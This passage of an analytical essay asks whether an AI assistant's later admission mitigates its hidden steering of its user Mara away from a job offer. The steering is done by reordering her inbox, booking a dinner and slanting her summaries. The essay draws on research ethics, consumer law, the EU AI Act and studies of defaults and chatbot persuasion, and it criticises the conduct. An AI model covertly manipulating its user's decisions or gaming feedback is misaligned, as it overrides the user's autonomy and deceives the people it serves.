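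That is close to the most that debriefing can offer, and many users were still angry. Um's point about planned apologies may be part of the reason. If you intend from the start to deceive people and apologize afterwards, the apology is hard to believe, because you valued the result more than their agreement and would presumably do it again. The harm also went beyond the people who were deceived. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. An honest account can add to this damage, because everyone who reads it learns that the next stranger might be a machine too.

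### Facebook's news feeds

Many people recalled a precedent, Facebook's study of "emotional contagion", published in 2014. For a week in 2012, the company changed the news feeds of about 689,000 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones. It then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. The effects were tiny but went in the expected direction. People who saw fewer positive posts, for example, wrote slightly less positively.

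Facebook's steering resembled the assistant's more closely than Zurich's did. The posts were real, and the company changed only which ones people were likely to see. It also claimed general permission. According to the published paper, users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy when they opened an account. Few users can have understood that as agreeing to an experiment on their moods. As Swissinfo recounts, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the study, and Facebook later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

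The Zurich team had its study reviewed but didn't get the participants' permission, and the permission Facebook had was too vague to mean much. Neither case tests the strongest version of the fourth view, in which each person clearly agrees beforehand and promptly gets an explanation afterwards. But both show how easily an influencer can interpret "general permission" to cover whatever it needs.

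### Where an assistant differs from a researcher

A well-run study has protections that an assistant lacks. Under the Common Rule, a review board needs at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and no member may review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. Mara's assistant plans the steering, judges for itself whether it is justified, and carries it out.

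If a company set up an outside board, the board couldn't examine every inbox every morning, so it would have to approve types of steering in advance and leave the details to the assistant. Zurich's group application worked similarly, and the study changed after the approval. The board would therefore need to inspect what the assistant had done and have the power to stop it.

A study also ends, and after the researcher explains it, the researcher and participant may never meet again. An assistant may work for someone for years, so it's unclear when "afterwards" is unless the agreement sets a date. The assistant would have to explain its steering after each decision, and Mara would need to renew her permission now and then based on what she had learned, because an agreement she made before seeing any examples is a poor basis for steering her in the fifth year.

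The most important difference is that a psychologist who deceives a volunteer is trying to learn what she will do, and usually has no stake in her choice, while the assistant is trying to get Mara to refuse the job. Here it is acting for her sake, but many assistants belong to companies that profit when users buy something, stay subscribed or keep talking. General permission would cover steering by those assistants too, and each would write the account of its own steering.

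A defender could reply that the assistant has the better motive. Miller and colleagues note that people usually justify everyday deception as good for the person deceived, whereas researchers mislead participants for the benefit of science and society. But an assistant that acts out of concern for Mara is also closer to the case that worries them most, in which a doctor deceives his own patients. In one of their examples, the gastroenterologist who ran a deceptive pain study was the patients' regular doctor. They relied on him for the truth about their health, as Mara relies on her assistant for the truth about her week.

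Researchers who deceive participants also need a reason why honesty wouldn't work. Mara gave that reason herself for the evening emails from shops, and there a general permission with a short list of subjects and a daily account seems enough. For the job, the assistant would need permission that explicitly covered decisions of that size, and it would have to explain what it had done before the offer closed. It would be easier to tell her at the start of the week than to meet both conditions.

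## Fifth view: an admission reduces blame and helps repair, but does not cancel the wrong

If a second assistant steered Mara in exactly the same way but told her it was all coincidence when she asked about that week, almost everyone would think worse of it than of her own assistant. People who hold the fifth view can explain why without conceding that an honest answer made the steering acceptable. They judge the steering and the answer separately, so they can say that her assistant was wrong to steer her before the deadline but right to answer her truthfully two weeks later.

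People who hold the first view also welcome the honest answer, but mainly because a lie would have been a further wrong. On the fifth view, the answer can also change how Mara should treat the assistant from now on and begin to put things right.

It is less obvious how an admission could reduce blame for something already done, but it might do so by giving evidence of good motives. Someone who confesses promptly and unasked, to his own disadvantage, probably wasn't trying to exploit you. The assistant in "told next day" gives Mara some such evidence. The one in "told on asking" gives her much less, because it may answer every direct question truthfully whatever it has done.

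A better explanation is that the assistant is no less to blame for what it did that week, but Mara now has less reason to resent it. People stay angry partly because the wrongdoer still stands by what he did, and they have much less reason to be angry once he stops. This explanation also works for "never told", where the assistant was equally to blame during the week and has done nothing since to change Mara's attitude. But it means that a truthful answer isn't enough by itself, because an assistant can tell the whole truth and still stand by the steering.

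### What an apology would have to contain

"Yes, I arranged it" is an admission but not an apology. A fuller answer might be: "I moved the recruiter's message down and booked the dinner because I wanted you to refuse. I should have told you what I thought and left the decision to you. I now sort messages about offers only by deadline, and I've drafted a note to the recruiter in case you want to ask about other jobs."

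The assistant's account of what it did has to be complete. This one leaves out the morning summary, so Mara might still think she came to worry so much about her sister that week on her own. The assistant's reason matters because Mara can use it to work out where else to look. If the assistant wanted to keep her in the country, she may want to check what it did with last year's invitation to a conference abroad.

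The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi has argued that a past wrong, if nobody repudiates it, stands as a claim that the victim may be treated that way, and that an apology withdraws the claim. On this account, the assistant withdraws the claim by saying that the steering was wrong. Admitting only the facts ("Yes, I arranged it") leaves the claim in place. It could even make things worse, because the assistant has now calmly told Mara how it handles her big decisions without saying that this is wrong.

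The assistant doesn't have to pretend the result was bad. It could say, "I still think you would have been unhappy there, but it wasn't my decision." If it also believes the steering was right, it can't honestly apologise, and it shouldn't fake an apology to calm Mara down. She would then at least learn that she needs to restrict or replace it.

She can check the assistant's promise to change, but the apology alone tells her little, because chatbots apologise very readily, sometimes for mistakes they haven't made. Um's doubt about planned apologies also applies here. If the assistant expected all along to apologise if she asked, the apology was part of the plan. A fixed sorting rule that she can inspect is better evidence that the assistant has changed than any expression of regret.

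### Who should apologise

Many people think software can't be blamed for anything. On a common view, someone deserves blame only if they could understand the reasons against what they did and act on them, and it is disputed whether any AI system meets that condition. Mara can get most of what she needs without settling whether the assistant can be blamed. The assistant is best placed to tell her what it did and why, provided it can report its own reasons accurately. Only the company that made it can retrain it, pay compensation or protect other users. The assistant's promise not to do it again gives her little assurance if the company installs a new version next month.

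The company didn't want Mara to refuse the job, but it may still be to blame. It was careless if it trained the assistant to make users report being happy with their decisions and never checked how the assistant achieved this. If it tested thoroughly for steering and missed one unusual case, it is less to blame, though it should still fix the fault and help Mara.

The European Commission draws a similar line when it interprets the EU's ban on manipulative AI. According to its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming the human feedback used to train it. The ban can cover such a system even if no human intended the manipulation. It doesn't cover merely incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm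 that is reasonably likely.

Mara can blame both the assistant and the company, because one's blame doesn't reduce the other's. A surgeon who operates drunk is just as much at fault even if the hospital failed to supervise him. She should watch for a company that leaves all the apologising to the assistant, since the company loses nothing by doing so.

### Ratifying what an agent did

The legal rule that seems most favourable to the assistant is ratification, which comes from agency law, the law governing people who act on behalf of others. If an agent acts without authority, the principal (the person the agent acts for) can ratify the act afterwards, giving it the same legal effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start.

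The American Law Institute sets out the US rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, sections 4.01 to 4.06. A principal is not bound by her ratification if she doesn't know the material facts and doesn't realise she is missing them. She also can't ratify so late that it would be unfair to third parties. An agent who obtains ratification by misrepresentation can't rely on that ratification.

Under another rule, a principal who ratifies an agent's act to avoid a loss can still hold the agent responsible. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable hotel without asking, and the principal keeps the booking because cancelling would waste the money. She has ratified it as far as the hotel is concerned, but she hasn't excused the agent. Mara may likewise make the best of staying at home, now that the job has gone, without excusing the assistant.

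The comparison is limited because the Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI assistant isn't legally an agent. More importantly, a principal ratifies things that someone did on her behalf, usually in dealings with other people. Mara could ratify the restaurant booking, which the assistant made in her name, but the steering was something it did to her. Ratification is a real case of later approval changing an act's legal status, but it supports the third view less than it first seems to.

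### Undoing a bargain

In contract law, a deceived party who later learns the truth can sometimes undo the contract. *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a chapter in an open law textbook, gives the example of a manufacturer who advertises a retread as a new tyre, where the buyer could sue for damages or for rescission, which means undoing the contract. Such a contract is called voidable because it stands unless the buyer chooses to undo it. She can lose that right if she learns the truth and carries on as though nothing were wrong.

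The manufacturer is still responsible after he admits what he did. The buyer learns from his admission that she has a choice, and she decides what to do. If the assistant had tricked Mara into buying an expensive subscription from its maker, an honest answer two weeks later might have let her get her money back.

But Mara turned a contract down, so she has nothing to rescind. The firm abroad did nothing wrong, and it has since hired someone else in good faith. Courts are generally reluctant to undo a deal that an innocent party has relied on, and they would be very unlikely to make the firm dismiss the new employee. In "told next day", the recruiter might reopen the offer, but as a favour. Two weeks later, the most she could hope for is probably money from the assistant's maker, and the amount would be hard to set because nobody knows whether she would have taken the job.

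### When the truth comes out before the sale

US consumer law is stricter about timing. In the 1970s, people selling encyclopedias for Britannica got into homes by posing as surveyors or saying they had come to deliver a prize. Householders learned it was a sales visit well before buying anything, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, still challenged the tactic. In 1976 it ordered the sales staff to show a card stating the purpose of the visit before they went in.

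The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) uses the term "misleading door openers" for deceptions that win a seller the first contact with a buyer. A seller who uses one may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before the purchase. The FTC lists ten court decisions from 1951 to 2015 that state or apply this principle, including *Resort Car Rental v. FTC*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1975.

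The FTC applies the same reasoning online. If an advertisement looks like a news story, a label on the page that opens after a reader clicks is too late, because the disguise has already led the reader to click. Disclosure generally has to come at the same time as the misleading claim. The advertisement still counts as deceptive if everything it says about the product is true, which is a useful answer to the defense that an AI never lied.

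By this standard, a confession would have been late even on the last evening, when Mara could still accept the job, because the assistant would already have used her trust in its sorting to direct her attention all week. That seems right, although telling her then would have been far better than telling her two weeks later.

The FTC's view of search engines is the closest parallel to Mara's case. People ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, using impartial criteria. The FTC considers it deceptive to rank some results higher because a company paid, without clearly disclosing this. Mara had a similar expectation about her mail. But nobody paid the assistant to move the recruiter's message down, and the policy statement covers only commercial speech. The FTC would have a more natural case against the assistant's maker if the maker had advertised the product as sorting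 mail by importance.

### Consent after a crime

Criminal courts don't accept consent given after the act. According to *It's Good to Be Autonomous*, such consent doesn't even reduce a completed offence to an attempt. English law once gave it some weight. A statute of 1285 made it a crime to ravish a woman if she had not agreed either beforehand or afterwards.

The article argues that the modern rule fits the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that making your own choices is part of living well. You can judge a film better after seeing it, but by then you can no longer choose whether to see it.

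The rare exceptions involve property. In *Holsey v. State*, a Georgia case from 1908, a man had ridden someone else's animal without permission. The owner let him choose between a whipping and paying, and he paid. The state prosecuted him anyway, but the appeal court threw out the conviction because the owner had accepted what happened and the offence was only a private wrong. The court stressed that such acceptance would not excuse a crime against society.

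Mara's complaint is partly like the owner's. If the company compensates her and she is satisfied, nobody else should insist that she stay angry. But if the assistant treats thousands of other users the same way, she can't settle the matter for them.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any of these older rules to covering what the assistant did. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission published guidelines interpreting the ban in February 2025. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission explains that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The ban covers only systems that meet all four conditions.

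| Condition | How the Commission interprets it | Mara's week |
|---|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Covers suppliers and professional users | Met by the assistant's maker |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Examples include drawing attention to one thing so that a person misses another, and tailoring persuasive messages to personal data | Probably met |
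| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision and so causing a decision she would not otherwise have made | The influence must be more than minor; an informed decision requires knowing how the system may affect your behaviour | Arguable |
| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic | Doubtful |

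There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this as a fifth condition.

The second condition used to be narrower. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, mentioned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Tegan Cohen argued that the draft targeted hidden content, such as images too brief to notice, whereas manipulation depends on hidden intent. A tobacco company that pays social media stars to smoke on camera hides nothing in the picture, but teenagers can't tell that anyone is trying to influence them. The intent behind Mara's dinner was hidden in the same way. The final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, so it is more likely to reach cases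 like hers.

On the third condition, the assistant clearly aimed to change Mara's decision, and the Commission accepts that a system can have such an aim even if its maker doesn't. Authorities don't have to prove that the influence took full effect, only that it was likely or able to do so. They usually consider how it would affect an average person, but they can look at one individual when the manipulation is personalised. It is harder to show that moving one message and booking one dinner appreciably impaired Mara's ability to decide, because she had read the offer and nobody stopped her from reading it again.

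### Was the harm significant?

The Commission would have authorities consider how severe the harm is, whether it lasts, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Irreversible harm typically counts as significant. Mara can't get the job back, which points towards a breach.

The ban may not apply, however. She has lost an opportunity, but she still has her home and her present income. The Commission also thinks the prohibitions should be read narrowly, because they carry the highest fines in the Act. One of its examples of a system outside the ban is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort and stress, but the long-term benefit to their health outweighs it.

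If the only harm was a single lost offer, Mara's case probably falls below the threshold. It would be stronger if the job had paid several times her salary, or if the assistant had kept many users away from work they wanted.

The smoking example also shows how this test differs from the argument about consent, because the test permits hidden influence that benefits people. Most people can agree that smokers are better off without cigarettes, but nobody can be as confident that Mara is better off without the job. Even if she is, the decision was hers, so although the ban probably doesn't cover the assistant, we can infer little from that about whether it wronged her.

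Other European laws may help her more. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that EU data protection rules forbid companies to use personal data in unexpected or misleading ways. She could hardly have expected the assistant to use what it knew about her sister's health and her oldest friendship to influence a career decision. Consumer law, too, does not require significant harm, though it mainly concerns what people buy. Parliament and the member states extended Article 5 itself in July 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Slovenian regulator's guide, notes that the amendment added prohibited practices, but the ban on manipulation still requires significant harm.

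### Could telling her later reduce liability?

None of the four conditions concerns disclosure after the event. If a system meets them all, its maker has broken the law, whatever the system tells people later. Openness beforehand can matter, however. The Commission says, for example, that an app that teaches languages by subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it works transparently and people freely agree to use it.

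Disclosure after the fact could still matter if it comes soon enough to limit the damage, because short-lived and reversible effects may count for less in deciding whether the harm was significant. If the assistant had told Mara the next day, and so helped her recover the job, she would have been left with little more than an awkward phone call. Such disclosure wouldn't always protect the maker, since the ban also covers systems that are merely likely to cause significant harm.

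An admission could also affect the fine. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99(7), authorities setting the amount consider, among other things, whether the company reported the breach itself, how far it cooperated, and what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected. This is very close to the fifth view, because owning up can reduce the penalty but doesn't undo the breach. But an assistant's answer to Mara is not a report to a regulator, so its maker would have to report the breach separately.

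By telling Mara that it wanted her to refuse, the assistant also gives her the evidence she would need for a complaint. A company worried about this might prefer an assistant that gives vaguer answers. Doctors and hospitals have the same problem, and many US states try to ease it by stopping patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence of negligence. Most of those states still let patients use an admission of fault. Legislators could encourage honest assistants by reducing penalties for companies that disclose steering early and by penalising those that train their systems to be evasive about it.

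### What the legal answers share

Telling the truth late does not by itself undo the breach in any of these areas. When it changes anything, it is usually because the wronged person can then act on it. A principal can ratify the agent's act, a buyer can return the tyre, and the owner of the animal could accept payment. If Mara can't act on what she learns, the assistant's honesty is worth less to her.

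The rules differ most over who can excuse the wrongdoer. Contract and agency law leave that decision to the person wronged. Criminal law does not, and the FTC can act against an encyclopedia seller even if a particular customer is happy with her purchase. An AI assistant calls for both approaches, because each user can forgive what it did to her, but the company has given the same assistant to other users.

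The FTC and the AI Act also differ over when the wrong is complete. The FTC can treat it as complete at the first deceptive contact. Under the AI Act, much depends on the harm that follows, so quick disclosure is more likely to make a difference. The FTC's approach fits Mara's complaint better if she objects to how the assistant influenced her, while the AI Act's fits better if she objects to losing the job.

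### Kind surprises and serious wrongs

Suppose Mara's partner books a weekend away for her birthday and asks the assistant to hide the hotel's emails until then. Suppose also that the assistant once held back a letter about a worrying scan because it thought she should enjoy her holiday first. In both cases, it later admits what it did. A critic might object that the fifth view treats both as wrongs that the admission reduces but doesn't cancel, even though the assistant has no reason to apologise for hiding the hotel's emails.

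The reply is that an admission leaves a wrong in place only if there was a wrong to begin with. Hiding the hotel booking took no important decision away from Mara, and the surprise was part of the present. Hiding the letter kept her from deciding about her own treatment when a delay might have mattered. So the assistant owes her a great deal for hiding the letter and nothing for hiding the booking, even though it made the same admission in both cases.

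A weakness of this reply is that the fifth view doesn't explain which steering is wrong, so it has to be combined with one of the other views. Someone who thinks the steering was acceptable because the assistant would openly defend it will see nothing to apologise for. The argument about consent supports the fifth view best, because the decision about the job was Mara's and the assistant could have told her what it thought.

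Most cases fall between the hotel and the scan, and the apology can vary with them. If the assistant dims the lights early to get Mara to bed, a brief explanation and a way to turn the dimming off are probably enough. But small interventions add up. Mara might shrug off each early night, each rearranged lunch and each invitation she saw too late, and still be appalled to learn that the assistant had been planning her social life for a year. It would then owe her an apology for the whole pattern, which she could only ask for if the assistant had kept a record of its interventions.

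## Whether telling people afterwards frees their choice

An honest answer is worth more to Mara if it lets her decide again for herself. The third view depends on this, because her approval counts for little if the steering is still producing it. The fourth view does too, since the point of giving her a full account in time is to let her change her mind. Both views assume that the dinner and the inbox stop affecting what she wants once she knows about them. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly with defaults and recently with AI systems that recommend books.

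### Filling in the same form twice

An advance directive is a document in which a person states what treatment she wants if she becomes too ill to speak for herself. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, with an average age of about 50, to complete a hypothetical directive online. Participants first chose an overall goal, such as living as long as possible or relieving pain. Then, for each of five treatments (resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a ventilator), they could accept it, decline it in favour of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else.

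The researchers had already ticked an answer to every question, and they assigned participants at random to forms with either the life-prolonging answers or the comfort answers ticked. To choose differently, a participant had to mark another option and initial it. Some people learned about the ticks before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. In both cases the researchers explained what a default is, and that there were two groups with opposite answers ticked. Everyone then completed the directive again on a form with nothing ticked.

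The table gives the share of answers favouring comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When people learned of the default | Which choice | Comfort ticked | Life-prolonging ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards | First, still unaware | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Afterwards | Second, aware, nothing ticked | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Beforehand | First, aware | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
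| Beforehand | Second, aware, nothing ticked | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

In the first row, nobody knew about the ticks, and the two groups were 16.7 points apart. When the same people knew everything and chose again on a blank form, the groups were still 11.0 points apart. The residual effect, which is the share of the steering's effect that remains after people learn of it and choose again, is therefore 11.0 divided by 16.7, or about two thirds.

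That figure is rough. Nearly all the narrowing came from people whose forms had favoured prolonging life, while the choices of those whose forms had favoured comfort hardly changed. If we count the answers that asked for treatment instead of those that declined it, the gap shrank only from 17.4 points to 14.8, so 85% of the effect remained. The study also had no group that chose twice without hearing about the default, so some of the narrowing may have come from the blank form and not from the explanation.

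The residual effect also describes groups rather than individuals, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the participants were still influenced by the ticks. Many would have given the same answers on any form, and nobody could tell from her own answers whether she was one of them. Mara likewise couldn't tell, even from a complete account of that week, whether she would have refused the job without the steering.

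Repeating an answer on the second form took as much effort as changing it, so ordinary inertia doesn't explain the result. Some people may have copied their earlier answers to avoid thinking about death twice in one sitting. Loewenstein and colleagues also suggest that participants may have wanted to be consistent, in which case the researchers would expect less carry-over in important real decisions. Or the first form may have changed how people thought about the treatments, and they still thought that way when they filled in the second.

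The answer the researchers had ticked had no detectable effect on people's choice of overall goal. More than three quarters chose relief from pain in every condition. They seem to have known what they wanted in general but been much less sure about dialysis. This fits the suspicion that undecided people are the easiest to steer.

The participants heard that other people had the opposite answers pre-ticked, so they had no reason to take the default as a recommendation. But Mara's assistant would tell her that it thought she would be happier at home, and she might take that as advice. An experiment on assistants like hers would have to separate the effect of the advice from any remaining effect of the steering.

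### Patients with real directives

Nobody's treatment depended on those online forms. *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment using real directives with 132 seriously ill outpatients, most of whom had lung cancer or chronic lung disease. The patients knew from the consent form that there were several versions, assigned at random, and that they could change their answers at any time.

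Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, 77% chose comfort as their overall goal when the form had it already ticked, 61% when nothing was ticked, and 43% when life extension was ticked. Compared with the blank form, the comfort default raised the share choosing comfort by 16 points and the life-extension default lowered it by 18. The online experiment couldn't separate these two effects. The ticks had also made no difference to the overall goal online, which Loewenstein and colleagues suggest was because their well-educated participants had firmer views.

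After the patients returned their forms, an investigator phoned them, explained the defaults and how other patients' forms had differed, read their answers back, and asked if they wanted to change anything. Of 95 patients, two wanted to reconsider. One named a different person to make decisions for him but kept his treatment choices, and the other didn't return a new form before the study ended. So nobody changed a treatment choice, and the residual effect, calculated as before, was 100%.

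The phone call was a weaker test than the second form, though, because it had a default of its own. A patient who said "no, that's fine" kept her old answers, while changing them meant more paperwork, and under Pennsylvania law a directive needed the signatures of two witnesses or a notary. That is a lot for someone with advanced lung disease to do when she is unsure of her choice anyway. Mara faces something similar in "told next day". Her refusal stands unless she rings the recruiter and explains herself, so if she does nothing, we learn little about what she now wants.

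A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), found a similar pattern. Among 264 patients who returned valid forms and had a debriefing, the shares choosing comfort in the three groups were 63.5%, 49.5% and 37.5%. The groups didn't differ in quality of life, place of death or the cost of their hospital care. The defaults changed what patients wrote down but apparently not what happened to them, so unlike Mara, who lost the job, a patient who left a steered answer in place may have lost nothing.

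Disclosure sometimes works much better than this. In an online experiment in Japan in 2024, researchers asked people about hypothetical low-salt meals, organ donation and vaccinations. Without a default, 58% chose the option the researchers were interested in, compared with 67% when that option was already ticked. After learning about the tick and choosing again, only 54% chose it, so on average none of the effect remained. The researchers explained that ticking an option in advance is known to lead many people to choose it, and they told some participants that the government or a drug company had wanted them to do so. In the vaccination questions, people who learned who was behind the default were more likely to change their answers. The effect that remains after disclosure therefore varies, and it may depend on how much the explanation reveals about the influencer.

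### Books chosen with an AI's help

A chatbot experiment comes closer than ticked boxes to the case of an assistant that manages someone's week. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to browse a catalogue of about 5,500 titles and pick one to receive after the study. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

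In one condition, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In three others, it tried to persuade people to pick a sponsored book. One of those three added a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, and another instructed the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
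|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so ordinary search hardly influenced anyone. The chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled the rate. The warning and label lowered it by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Concealment made the model less persuasive, but the model still influenced many more people than either method that only changed the order of the books.

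The third column shows the average score. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most people scored zero, because only 22.3% noticed any bias when the chatbot persuaded them without a label, and 14.6% when it also concealed the persuasion. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it was promoting.

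The way the models persuaded people also resembles what Mara's assistant did. They praised sponsored books almost every time, but people were most likely to pick one when the model had attached caveats to the other books or described them perfunctorily. Salvi and colleagues point out that the models chose these tactics in response to each conversation, so the link may not be causal. Still, underselling the alternatives is close to what the assistant did when it moved the recruiter's message down the inbox.

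### What the fall of five points measures

After picking a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. The researchers then told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points.

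The second choice doesn't show how much of the persuasion the truth undid, because it was between the book and a dollar, and nobody could go back to the catalogue. Most of the people who had kept their book kept it again, but a reader who now thought she would have preferred a different novel might still keep the one she had because it was worth more to her than a dollar. Another might like her book as much as before but take the dollar because she was annoyed at the chatbot. Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall as reactance, people's tendency to push back when they feel that someone has manipulated them.

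The measure also misses most of the participants, because roughly two thirds had taken the dollar the first time and had no book to give up. Some of those who kept a book had one that wasn't sponsored. The fall of 5 points is less trivial than it sounds. The starting level was about 35%, so around one in seven of the people who had kept a book gave it up.

We can't calculate from these figures how much of the effect remained after the debriefing. To measure that, the researchers would have had to ask people to choose again from the same catalogue, with every book described neutrally, and count how many picked a sponsored one. Persuasion raised the share who did so from 22.4% to 61.2%, a difference of 38.8 points. If 42% of the persuaded group had picked a sponsored book the second time, and the search group had stayed at 22.4%, about half the effect would have remained.

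The fall was also the same size among people who had seen the warning and labels all along. They already knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, yet the debriefing still changed some minds. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. If they are right, telling people "this book is sponsored" is much less useful than telling them "I described the other books badly so that you would choose this one." Mara would likewise learn more from hearing why the message was low in her inbox than that the assistant sorts her mail with her wellbeing in mind.

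### Why an influence can outlast the truth

Debriefing doesn't always work, because people can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores unrelated to their performance. Even after the researchers explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, people given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores rated theirs.

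A likely explanation is that people had already found reasons for their scores. Someone who hears that she did well may remember that friends often confide in her, and decide that she is a good judge of people. When she learns that the score was false, that memory is still true, so she goes on believing she is a good judge of people. In a second experiment, the researchers also explained belief perseverance, and this fuller debriefing largely removed people's mistaken views of themselves.

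Mara had a week to do the same kind of thing. Reading about her sister each morning, she may have pictured a phone call from the hospital and a long flight home. Learning why the news was at the top of her summary doesn't make that picture less vivid or less accurate. Her case is harder to put right than the false scores because everything she believes about her sister is true. The steering may have led her to give the news too much weight, and she can't work out how much it should have had from any fact about the inbox.

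Work on choice blindness suggests that people are also bad at reporting why they chose something. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons, some of which mentioned features that only the rejected face had. In later work by the same group, people who had received a switched photograph became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected when they saw the pair again.

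Mara was deciding about a job, not a photograph, and nobody has deceived her about what she chose. But she has probably spent two weeks telling friends why she refused, and each explanation may have made the refusal feel more like her own. If the assistant asks whether she had good reasons, she will sincerely say yes, but her answer is weak evidence about what moved her at the time.

### Knowing about a pull without knowing how to correct for it

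Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, argue that disclosure often fails because people don't know how to use it. They start from the default, think first of reasons to keep it, and then see any change as a loss. Knowing that someone set the default to influence them doesn't tell them which of their thoughts it produced.

In one of their seven experiments, the researchers gave away hot chocolate at a university. A sign said that the drink came with whipped cream, or without it, unless the customer asked otherwise. On some days, a second sign explained that this default was meant to influence people. Without the explanation, 100% took cream when it was the default and 6% when it wasn't. With the explanation, the figures were 90% and 2%. Disclosure also failed to weaken the effect of defaults when students decided what to share on an imaginary social network,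 and when online workers decided how many paid surveys to complete.

People did pay attention to the explanations. In another experiment, participants imagined renting a flat from a landlord who offered optional extras. When he disclosed that he had presented the choice in a way meant to influence them, they chose fewer of the luxury extras that mainly benefited him. But they cut back whether or not the extras were included by default, so the default still affected how many they chose.

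Participants rated his conduct 4.98 out of 7 for ethics if he explained the default before they chose, and 4.42 if he explained it afterwards. They were also less willing to deal with him again after a late explanation. This supports the common-sense idea that owning up late is worse, but these participants didn't choose a second time, so their ratings don't measure the residual effect.

Steffel and colleagues did reduce the default's effect by asking some people to write down, before choosing, why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each extra. Among people who had only read the disclosure, those with the upgrades included took 4.4 more of them than those who had to add them. Among people who also wrote down reasons, the difference was 2.4. In a follow-up, making people wait at least a minute and think carefully had no such effect, because extra time alone didn't lead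 them to think about both options.

The last experiment is the most relevant to a late confession. All participants wrote down reasons, some before choosing and some after. Reasons written afterwards tended to lean further towards the default, although the difference was only marginally significant. If Mara compares the two lives only after she has refused the job, her comparison may favour the refusal. It is also unclear whether balanced notes would free someone who has already chosen, because the people who benefited from them in these experiments wrote them before choosing.

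### Perhaps they like what they chose

People may also keep steered choices because they are happy with them. The patients who didn't change their directives may have thought the answers were fine. The readers whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books as often as other readers did, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. If so, Mara could learn everything about how she was steered, stick to her refusal, and be entirely free in doing so.

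The reading must be right about some people. Someone who learns that a friend recommended a restaurant for selfish reasons may keep eating there because the food is good. So a large effect that remains after disclosure doesn't prove that anyone is unable to choose differently.

But in the experiments on directives, chance decided which answers people started with, and groups that started with opposite answers continued to differ. If they were all content, what they were content with depended on which answers had been ticked for them. Many of those who were happy with comfort care would presumably have been just as happy with the opposite answer if their form had started with it. So if people kept their answers because they were content, we still need to explain why they like whatever they were steered into, and there are at least two possible reasons.

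One explanation is that patients never had a strong preference. Halpern and colleagues draw this conclusion, and report that patients were equally satisfied with their end-of-life planning whichever form they had, with average ratings above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups. If a patient has no preference between two answers, learning about the default gives her no reason to switch, and her choice is already as free as it could be. The satisfaction scores are only mild support for this explanation, since patients were rating the planning as a whole, not the answers they had given.

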